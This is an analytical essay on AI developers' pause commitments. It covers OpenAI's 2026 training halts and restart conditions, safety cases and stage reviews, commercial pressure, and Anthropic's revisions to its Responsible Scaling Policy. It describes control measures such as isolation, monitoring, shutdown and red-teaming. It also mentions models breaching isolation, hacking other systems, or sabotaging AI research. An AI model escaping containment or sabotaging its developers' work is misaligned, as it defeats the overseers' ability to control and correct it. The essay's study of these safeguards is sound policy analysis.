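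The halt also delayed the planned release of GPT-6.1, because it covered evaluations as well as training. OpenAI can't responsibly release a frontier model until its staff can run the pre-release tests. A halt on training alone need not delay a model that has finished training.

### What counts as a reason to restart?

A company can end a halt after a fixed time, when it has completed certain safeguards, or when its leaders feel confident. The promises to halt development that METR surveyed imply that a halt should end when the safeguards are complete.

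A fixed period is the easiest condition to verify, because anyone who knows when the halt began can count the days. The company can also budget for the cost. But the length of the halt isn't tied to the danger. A two-week pause ends too early if engineers need three weeks to repair a network, and wastes 11 days if they need only three. OpenAI's "two-week pause" in August sounds like this kind of halt, but the company described it as time for hardening its systems, so it probably chose the length afterward.

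In September, OpenAI made the restart conditional on safeguards. According to the incident report that Kahn quotes, the company would first confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out "additional red-teaming of the system", which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. Engineers can test whether they have closed a known gap, but "additional" red-teaming is a much vaguer condition, because either an afternoon or a month of attacks would satisfy it.

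OpenAI needed both parts of the condition. Kahn argues that the September incident shows the security improvements announced in August were insufficient. Repairing the gap that caused one incident doesn't show that a model won't find another, so a restart based only on that repair would have left OpenAI in much the same position as before.

Besides repairing the gap, the company added blocks at two layers, which it describes as independent, and now has teams of its strongest models look for ways through the isolation. If each layer fails against one attempt in 100 and the failures are unrelated, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both, but thousands of agents can make that many attempts quickly. If the same engineering team made the same mistake in both layers, the second adds almost nothing.

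OpenAI gave the press a different condition, telling the Associated Press that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The two statements are compatible, since test results could make the leaders confident. An advantage of using confidence as the condition is that an experienced person can take account of a worry that nobody thought to put on a list. But outsiders can't check it, and the people who must be confident are under pressure to restart. If the red team had reported on September 30 that it wanted another week, the incident report would have supported waiting, while the press statement would have left the decision to an unspecified "we".

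Completed safeguards are the best of these conditions for ending a halt if the company sets the passing score before anyone knows the results. Leaders could extend the halt if they were still worried, but not shorten it. A minimum period might also help when staff need time to notice problems that no test covers.

Restart conditions are harder to write for a halt triggered by a capability threshold than for one triggered by an incident. After an incident, engineers can usually find what failed and repair it. When a model becomes able to break into hardened systems, nothing has failed, and the model still has that ability when the halt ends. The company has to show that its controls are strong enough for a more dangerous model, without a specific flaw to fix or an obvious point when the work is done.

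### Safety cases

On September 28, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a more demanding way to justify a restart. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" to use in a particular setting.

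A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, OpenAI might claim that a run cannot do serious harm outside its research cluster. To support this, it could argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would detect an attempt within minutes, and that staff could stop the job almost at once. The evidence might be red-team results, measured detection times and a recent drill in stopping a job. A reviewer would look for claims that the evidence doesn't support. If a reviewer had asked for proof of the automatic shutdown before September 20, they might have discovered that it didn't work.

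A safety case is better than a leader's unexplained confidence because it gives colleagues something specific to dispute. It is also better than a checklist, on which an engineer could tick "automatic shutdown installed" without asking whether the rest of the safety plan depends on it. But the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and they may stop looking for problems once the argument reads well. Someone outside the project needs to try to refute it, preferably someone whose work is not waiting for the restart.

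Training makes safety cases harder to write. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case in terms of deploying a system in a given context, and aircraft engineers can describe the aircraft they want to fly. But a reinforcement learning run changes the model and is supposed to make it more capable, so evidence that the isolation held on the first day may not apply to the model three weeks later. OpenAI would have to update the safety case during the run and decide beforehand how much the model can improve before the old evidence no longer applies.

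OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This leaves the standard for a restart unsettled. It is unclear whether OpenAI had prepared even the simpler documentation for the runs it resumed on October 1.

### Reviews between stages

By November, OpenAI had also placed safety reviews between the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The table summarizes the arrangement as 日本時事新聞 reported it.

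| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model |
| Internal deployment | With access to the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Further safety tests, with outside testing for the most capable models |
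| External deployment | With customers | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | |

A run already under way continues unless someone interrupts colleagues and justifies the cost of halting it. At a review, by contrast, the model stays where it is until someone approves the move, so doubt or delay keeps it there. This helps in a company where few people want to be the one who says stop.

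The move from research to internal deployment deserves the strictest review. OpenAI describes it as a major change in risk, because a model previously confined to a closed environment can now affect the systems the company builds its products on. Alignment must then provide much of the protection that isolation provided before. OpenAI adds some smaller stops at this stage. For example, staff who use its coding agent Codex must, by default, also use a checker that sends potentially dangerous actions back to them. The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, and it would be useful to know how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model that thousands of employees were using.

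These reviews do not limit how capable a model can become during research. A model can gain ability for months without moving to another stage, so a promise to stop training needs its own checks during the run. OpenAI says it will stop training if the evidence falls short of its standard, but it does not say how often staff must examine the evidence, so its promise does not yet provide those checks.

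### Planning for the next pause

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to have to "hit pause" again. A company that expects more halts can prepare for them, mainly to limit the cost of idle people and computers. Salaries and computer leases are due whether or not training continues. Researchers whose project has stopped may also press for an early restart or leave for a competitor that is still training.

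The losses from a halt affect the decision to stop as well as how long the halt lasts. In the earlier calculation, pausing for a safe model does as much harm as failing to pause for a dangerous one, so the company should pause only if the chance of danger is above 50%. If it can halve the harm of a false alarm by giving staff and computers other useful work, the threshold falls to about 33%.

OpenAI had some work to give its staff during a halt. In August it shifted resources toward safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September, staff had an incident to investigate and a network to strengthen. But a specialist in training algorithms can't necessarily audit a network, and a halt on internal use takes away the AI agents that many employees now work with.

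A complete halt can delay the repair needed to end it. OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack its own isolation measures, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. If nobody may run those models, they can't help test the repair. A good plan would specify in advance which tests may continue, in which environment and under whose supervision. Staff who invent exceptions during a halt will find it hard to limit them.

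Researchers who can't train a model during a halt can still prepare data and write code for the next run. When the halt ends, the company may recover most of the lost time, so the pause may do it little harm partly because it delayed very little. This is a serious objection to keeping everyone busy if the purpose was to give alignment research time to catch up, since the work on capabilities never slowed down, but it doesn't matter if the purpose was to repair a network. Companies that promise to pause should therefore say which kinds of preparation must stop too.

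A company also has to plan how to pay for a halt, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. Continued sales of existing models would have covered part of the cost. Anthropic could also have kept a cash reserve, avoided contracts that required a new model by a certain date, and arranged to use idle training computers to serve customers. But it did not say how long a halt it could afford, and it no longer makes the promise. A reserve that covers a 12-day halt would be of little use at a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, where a halt could last months if nobody yet knows what safeguards would be adequate.

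## How does commercial pressure enter the decision?

Anthropic could now afford a much longer halt than 12 days. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its stock market listing on November 19 raised $81.3 billion and was the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

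OpenAI has less financial room to pause. Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It recently completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round, which would cover roughly one more quarter with a loss that size (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

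| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Stock market listing | November 19, 2026 | Delayed until 2027 |
| Valuation | Briefly above $2 trillion on its first day of trading | $1.25 trillion in the current funding round |

Anthropic's results come from its securities filing, while OpenAI's come from press reports of what it told investors. Accounting explains part of the revenue gap, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.

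Commercial pressure affects the decision indirectly, for example through a launch date that leaves little time for tests or a fall in the value of employees' shares. A halt of a few weeks probably wouldn't make either company run out of money.

### What a delay costs

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the cost of delaying a model, but it can be roughly estimated. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth depended on new models, and a pause delayed it by a month, Anthropic would take in about $1.8 billion less in a quarter. The same calculation for OpenAI gives $1.1 billion. These estimates are too high if existing models produce much of the growth, and too low if customers switch to a rival permanently.

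Losing customers is the more serious worry, and executives had good reason for it in 2026. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures, then recovered with new models, more emphasis on AI agents and aggressive price cuts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its own models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. An executive deciding whether to pause has therefore seen customers respond to a rival's launch within months.

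Safeguards cost money too. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes 20% more computing power, but only for the models it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to the company's total computing use if those models accounted for a tenth of it, and 10% if they accounted for half. OpenAI has not disclosed the share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

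OpenAI can afford this cost for now, but it does not expect to make a profit before 2030. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Monitoring is a monthly expense that rises as the models grow, whereas the cost of a pause stops growing when the pause ends.

### Contracts and shares

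Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and halting a training run does not reduce any of these bills. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing to meet its obligations. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic also warned investors that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and put its access to computers at risk.

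A short halt might have been fairly cheap for Anthropic in the third quarter. The company was buying computing power under short-term contracts at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones, and it attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to this. It could have used idle training computers to serve customers, replacing some of those purchases. The saving would disappear once Anthropic's long-term capacity arrived, especially if the halt had delayed the models that were supposed to use it.

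The harm a pause does to the business also depends on which threshold triggers it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, as a plan to have AI automate AI research. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Automated AI research is also one of the abilities for which Anthropic's policy set thresholds. On his reading, a halt over automated research would interrupt the plan on which the company's future depends, while a halt over biology would delay a product.

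Anthropic's outside shareholders have little formal power to prevent a pause. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders couldn't easily remove a board for pausing.

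However, they can sell their shares, and staff would lose money if the price fell. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026). An employee with $5 million in shares who sold a tenth at the opening price would still lose $900,000 on the rest if the price then fell by 20%. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees, who have a very large financial stake, can together overrule the Trust, whose members have none.

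OpenAI has to keep persuading private investors to fund its losses. In October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The shortfall emerged soon after the September halt ended. Another halt would probably be harder to explain to the same investors.

### One week to test GPT-4o

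A launch date can weaken a commitment without anyone deciding to break it. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the date. One employee said OpenAI "basically failed at the process" and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

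OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the tests were sufficient but that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI later published a Medium rating for the model, which allowed its release under the framework then in force.

Nobody has shown that GPT-4o crossed a threshold that should have stopped its release, but the schedule still mattered because it reversed the burden of proof. When a company sets the launch date before it has the test results, the safety team has to find a reason for delay before time runs out, and an unfinished test counts in favor of release. A company whose written policy requires it to rule out dangerous capabilities before release can therefore end up releasing a model unless the team proves it has them.

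### A promise worth making but not worth keeping

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a general explanation for broken promises of this kind in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. If people believe the announcement, they stay away and nobody needs a dam. But if they build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them, and people who foresee this have no reason to stay away. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the choice that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes.

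A pause commitment can have the same problem. Suppose a company gains 4 units of value in trust by promising to pause. It estimates a 20% chance that it will have to pause, which would lose it 15 units. The expected loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3 units, so the company expects a net gain of 1 unit and makes the promise.

When the trigger comes, the company already has the benefit of the promise, and the 20% chance has become a certainty. It would now lose 15 by pausing. By proceeding it would lose 11, made up of 8 in reputation and 3 in harm that it would bear itself, so breaking the promise leaves it 4 better off.

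The company saves more if it can reinterpret the rule without anyone noticing. Its reputation survives, so proceeding costs only 3, which is 12 less than pausing. Even with a 50% chance of exposure, the expected cost of reinterpreting the rule is 7, less than half the cost of pausing. Ambiguous wording is therefore valuable to a company under pressure, even if its executives were sincere when they signed the commitment.

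Outsiders can do the same arithmetic. If they expect the company to proceed, they won't trust its promise, and it loses the 4. When the trigger comes, the company proceeds anyway and bears harm of 3, which at a 20% chance is an average loss of 0.6. A company that could bind itself would have gained 1. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules is based on this difference, since being free to choose later leaves the company worse off from the start.

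In this example, the company would keep its promise to pause if breaking it cost more than 15, for instance because the loss of reputation was 13 instead of 8, or if pausing cost less than 11. Harm to the public counts only where the company bears it, as in the earlier calculation of how sure a company should be.

An unbreakable promise would also be risky, because the people who wrote it might have overlooked something. Susanne Lohmann, a political economist, studied this trade-off for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty deters the government from interfering in ordinary times, but in a severe economic shock, overruling the banker would be worth the penalty. Similarly, if a company would lose 20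 units of value by breaking a pause commitment, it would accept a pause that lost it 15 but not one that lost it 40.

Lohmann's solution suits central banks better than AI companies. A severe shock hurts the whole economy, so the public may well benefit when the government overrides the central bank. But a pause that is extremely expensive for an AI company could still be worth it for everyone else. An escape clause should therefore depend on whether the pause would reduce the danger, not on how much money the company would lose. Companies dispute that a pause would reduce the danger when they argue that pausing alone helps no one.

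In her model, the banker knows that the government can overrule a decision, so in a severe shock the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. The government gets much of what it wants and never has to overrule anyone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could do the same if the chief executive opposed a halt, by recommending extra monitoring instead. On record, the chief executive would have followed the group's advice. If a company has never overruled its safety advisers, outsiders therefore can't tell from that alone whether the advisers are independent or have learned what the company will accept.

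### Continuing because one started

Executives don't always compare costs dispassionately, and may also continue a project because they chose it themselves. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a financial executive at a fictional company.

Half of the students decided which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The rest learned that an earlier executive had already made the choice. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that students gave to the originally chosen division.

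| | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | 13.07 | 9.18 |
| Someone else made the first choice | 9.43 | 8.35 |

Students who were responsible for a bad choice gave the failing division about $3.6 million more than students who had inherited the same failure. Staw explained this as an attempt to justify the original decision.

Later evidence is mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, including decisions about advertising and product design, and found little sign of the effect. A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for the first decision do tend to invest more after bad news. The effect is probably real but depends on the situation, and students dividing imaginary money don't risk their jobs or savings.

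The experiment is also an imperfect match for a capability threshold. Staw's students escalated when their chosen division was failing, while a model that reaches a threshold has usually done what its developers hoped. His result applies more directly to a safety method that has stopped working. An executive who approved a way of isolating models, for instance, may be too willing to spend another month repairing it when the company should stop and replace it. That is a reason to have someone else judge whether the repair is good enough.

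### Pressure on people who advise caution

An employee who recommends a halt takes a personal risk. If the company pauses and the model turns out to be safe, colleagues can see the missed launch, and their shares may lose value. If the company proceeds with a dangerous model and nothing happens for a year, the employee looks wrong even though the danger was real. These risks can discourage employees from recommending a halt even when nobody threatens them. Managers can also apply pressure openly, as they did with the engineers at Thiokol, the maker of Challenger's booster rockets.

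Several people whose jobs involved raising such concerns left OpenAI in 2026. Besides Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Axios named Chloé Bakalar, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. Bakalar, the head of ethics, stayed less than a year; Achiam, the chief futurist, had earlier led work on keeping the company to its mission; and Agarwal had led safety teams. Axios did not say why they left, and people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, so these departures alone are weak evidence of commercial pressure.

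David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken" when he resigned, Digital Market Reports reported in October 2026. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The halts of August and September partly support that reply, but both followed security incidents, so they are little evidence of how the company treats an employee who urges caution before anything has gone wrong.

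A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* Anthropic later acknowledged in its prospectus that concern about catastrophic risk exists "within our organization".

Resignations can attract public attention, but they also change who takes part in the next decision. Suppose four members of a ten-person safety team would support a halt. If three of them resign in protest, only one of the remaining seven would support it. The company may then reach agreement more easily, even though no one has changed their mind.

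### When pausing pays

A pause can also serve a company's commercial interests, for instance by persuading researchers to stay, as Andrew Freedman argued about OpenAI's pause. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, and they may take their knowledge to a competitor. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development. A company that ignores its own threshold could therefore upset a good part of its technical staff. But other researchers may leave if a halt stops their work.

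Liability is another reason for caution. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. The company would have to pay the uninsured part. That gives a company worth more than a trillion dollars a strong incentive to avoid an accident costing tens of billions. The incentive weakens for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and a lawsuit after a global catastrophe may be worth little to anyone.

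A stock market listing might strengthen this incentive. A company that tells shareholders it follows a safety framework, then quietly reinterprets the framework to avoid a halt, could face claims that it misled them. In the worked example, proceeding costs 11 and pausing costs 15. If lawsuits added 3 to the cost of proceeding and the loss of researchers added 2, proceeding would cost 16, so the company would do better to pause.

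Customers may also reward restraint. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, according to its president, and they have good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents break into other companies' systems. Sam Altman said in August that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", but added that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon.

Anthropic has already given up business to keep one of its limits. It refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is still fighting the designation in court, and it warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers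 to delay or cancel purchases. This shows an AI company will sometimes accept a large commercial risk for a principle, although limiting what customers may do costs it less than limiting its ability to build its next model.

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the quarter when its halts began, which should reassure executives who fear that any halt would be ruinous. But the company released Astra before the quarter ended, and the results would not yet show any sales lost through delays to later models.

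## What happens when a company changes the rule before it has to obey it?

A company that expects an expensive pause can amend its promise before it triggers. The company then avoids openly breaking the promise, and the change may be right if the promise was a bad one. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy went from version 2.2 in May 2025 to version 3.4 in July 2026, while Anthropic's models were approaching the thresholds.

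### Eight days before the safeguards took effect

Anthropic issued version 2.2 on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The new version narrowed what one of those safeguards had to achieve.

The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must stop from stealing its model weights. Before version 2.2, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means very skilled employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop an engineer who had legitimate access and the skill to copy the weights unnoticed.

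Anthropic argued that neither of the relevant dangers depended much on an employee who might steal the model's weights. With biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought they were more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. With automated AI research, the main worry was that a model would sabotage the company's work, which requires no theft.

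The argument about biology is weaker than it looks. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely, but it doesn't limit the number of users, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, describes confusion inside the company about what the standard required in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Some colleagues thought that even skilled engineers with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read the standard less strictly, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that version even without its limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Version 2.2 of the policy adopted the less strict reading.

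Nobody has shown that Anthropic would have failed under the older wording, though outsiders can't rule it out. A company with eight days left to meet a requirement is poorly placed to judge whether the requirement is necessary.

### Version 3.0

The rewrite of February 24, 2026, version 3.0, went much further. Anthropic had previously called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund read this as an implied promise to pause, which the rewrite removed.

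| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Interim safeguards; no further training without the required security | No general promise to stop |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds: doing an entry-level researcher's whole job, and dramatically accelerating progress | One threshold: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Stronger protection of the weights, against state-backed thieves | Expected of Anthropic at the higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
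| Less careful rivals | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from lighter safeguards and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold in the same month that it struggled to rule out, using a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. The change probably spared the company little work, though it looks convenient, because the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place and Anthropic had already written a report on sabotage risk. It did remove Anthropic's duty to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level.

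The change to the higher threshold mattered more. Anthropic kept the threshold at the same level of ability, a doubling of the pace of progress, but no longer tied it to any general duty to stop.

Some promises remained firm. Anthropic said it would maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. It also promised to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that can double the pace of progress, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

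These two promises reverse how Anthropic used to treat uncertainty. Its rule-out standard required a company to add safeguards if it was unsure about its own model, but the new provisions let a company carry on if it is unsure about its rivals' models. It will nearly always be unsure, because rivals keep their strongest models and many of their safeguards secret. Karnofsky doesn't expect this part of the policy to have much effect, good or bad.

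To replace the pressure of a possible halt, Anthropic introduced its roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals in the first version included keeping centralized records of all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for threats, and having an internal team that could find more ways past the safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in the company's reward program. The roadmap also set a goal of launching "moonshot" research into security. By April 2, Anthropic had launched that research and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. The new goals are a better test because starting a project is easy.

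### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Part of the explanation was the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic had found in biology. Karnofsky, who helped design these commitments in 2023, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross before they caused serious risk but when the evidence was already strong enough to persuade governments. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe and can't convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused during that period would mostly look like it was "crying wolf".

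Rivals were another reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping would not "actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He therefore argues that the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather that both hold back than that both race, but neither trusts the other. He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that has dropped back may find it harder to get an agreement.

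Anthropic also doubted that it could build the later safeguards alone. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and the policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had concluded that the strongest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to get this protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar.

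The policy had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, so Anthropic could have defined them to be easy to satisfy instead of dropping its promise. It considered this but decided that it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, because outsiders would have found a weak definition much harder to notice than a missing promise.

Karnofsky also predicted that no leading AI company would unilaterally pause for a significant time because of a policy like this. That prediction has held up fairly well. OpenAI's halts later that year are the closest thing to a counterexample, but they lasted weeks, and security incidents explain them at least as well as the company's framework does.

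### The incentive not to declare

Karnofsky's most troubling argument is that a pause commitment can discourage honest risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would force it to stop or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the safeguards adequate. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

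This is unusually good evidence, because insiders rarely describe such pressure while they still work for the company. It also casts some doubt on the follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey, because a company doesn't have to pressure anyone if everybody already knows which answer would cause problems.

On this argument, a milder rule could make people safer because the company would be more willing to admit that the rule applies. Suppose a strict rule requires a halt, which would prevent 80% of the expected harm from a dangerous model, and a milder rule requires a public report and some extra monitoring, which would prevent 10%. If the company admits to one dangerous model in ten under the strict rule and nine in ten under the milder one, the strict rule prevents 8% of the expected harm and the milder rule prevents 9%.

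The mild rule prevents only slightly more harm than the strict one, even with so much concealment. If the company would admit to two dangerous models in ten under the strict rule, that rule would prevent 16% of the harm, more than the mild rule does. So the incentive to conceal does not justify the change on its own. Karnofsky's case also depends on his claim that a halt by one company achieves little. If a halt would prevent only 20% of the harm, because rivals would soon build something equally dangerous, the strict rule would prevent 4% and the mild rule would be better.

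A strict rule can also help before anyone reaches the threshold, by making people build safeguards in time. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak on weapons questions, because it got many busy departments to cooperate. But he thinks they were motivated mostly by embarrassment and a clear shared goal, and less by the threat of a halt. When staff turned to the next safety level, the urgency disappeared because the goals looked out of reach. They could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was still far off.

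Another way to deal with the incentive is to keep the halt and let someone outside the company declare when the threshold has been reached. Karnofsky is cautious even about compulsory outside review. He worries that a careless reviewer could do great damage, because the public would trust its verdict and the company could not answer without revealing secrets. He also found few organizations with both the expertise and enough distance from Anthropic's staff. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help such organizations develop by committing to work with them.

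### Was it ever a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. In the original policy, the company promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had quoted that passage and replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

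Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Hubinger answered that he had only said the policy made its conditions clear, never that they would stay the same. Habryka replied that the text had always left out the decisive condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea when the time came.

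Habryka's argument is stronger than Karnofsky's. If a company can cancel a commitment as soon as it becomes difficult to keep, outsiders learn little more from it than they would from a forecast. Karnofsky is right that the policy always allowed revisions, and that METR's first proposal in 2023 already included the idea of an escape clause. But readers could reasonably expect a revision to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the general duty to stop. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, admitted that he and some colleagues had given a much more ironclad impression of the commitment in 2023 and 2024, and called this poor judgment.

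The older escape clause also gave Anthropic less freedom than version 3.0 does. As Mowshowitz points out, the clause depended on what a less careful rival had done or was about to do, whereas version 3.0 generally lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. This matters because Anthropic has been at or near the front for much of 2026, and the leading company would have found the old clause hardest to invoke.

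Mowshowitz nevertheless accepts much of Anthropic's case. He thinks that announcing the change early showed more integrity than quietly editing the policy just before a release, and he doesn't want the company to pause only because it once said it would. But he argues that breaking a promise does harm even when there is a good reason for it. He no longer accepts the word "commitment" for anything in the policy and prefers "intending". He has also said that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, he will publicly admit he was wrong.

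Williams and Freund are less hostile, but they fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting any of its new transparency. A halt would show the world that the company took a danger seriously. They doubt that anyone would react as strongly to a report in which the company acknowledges a high risk and then justifies going ahead. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could easily have kept, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals.

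But they had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. They compare the new policy with pausing and falling behind, and with keeping the promise and then invoking the escape clause. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an openly weaker policy to either, though they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

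Both critiques include the objection that if a company can't risk slowing down alone, it should campaign loudly for rules that slow everyone down. In early 2026, Anthropic's critics saw little such campaigning. Anthropic partly answered the objection in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, less than two months after adopting version 3.0, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, mainly because it was so good at hacking. Only selected organizations got access. METR had tested an early version in March and estimated that it could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The plausible range was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because METR's tests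 had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model.

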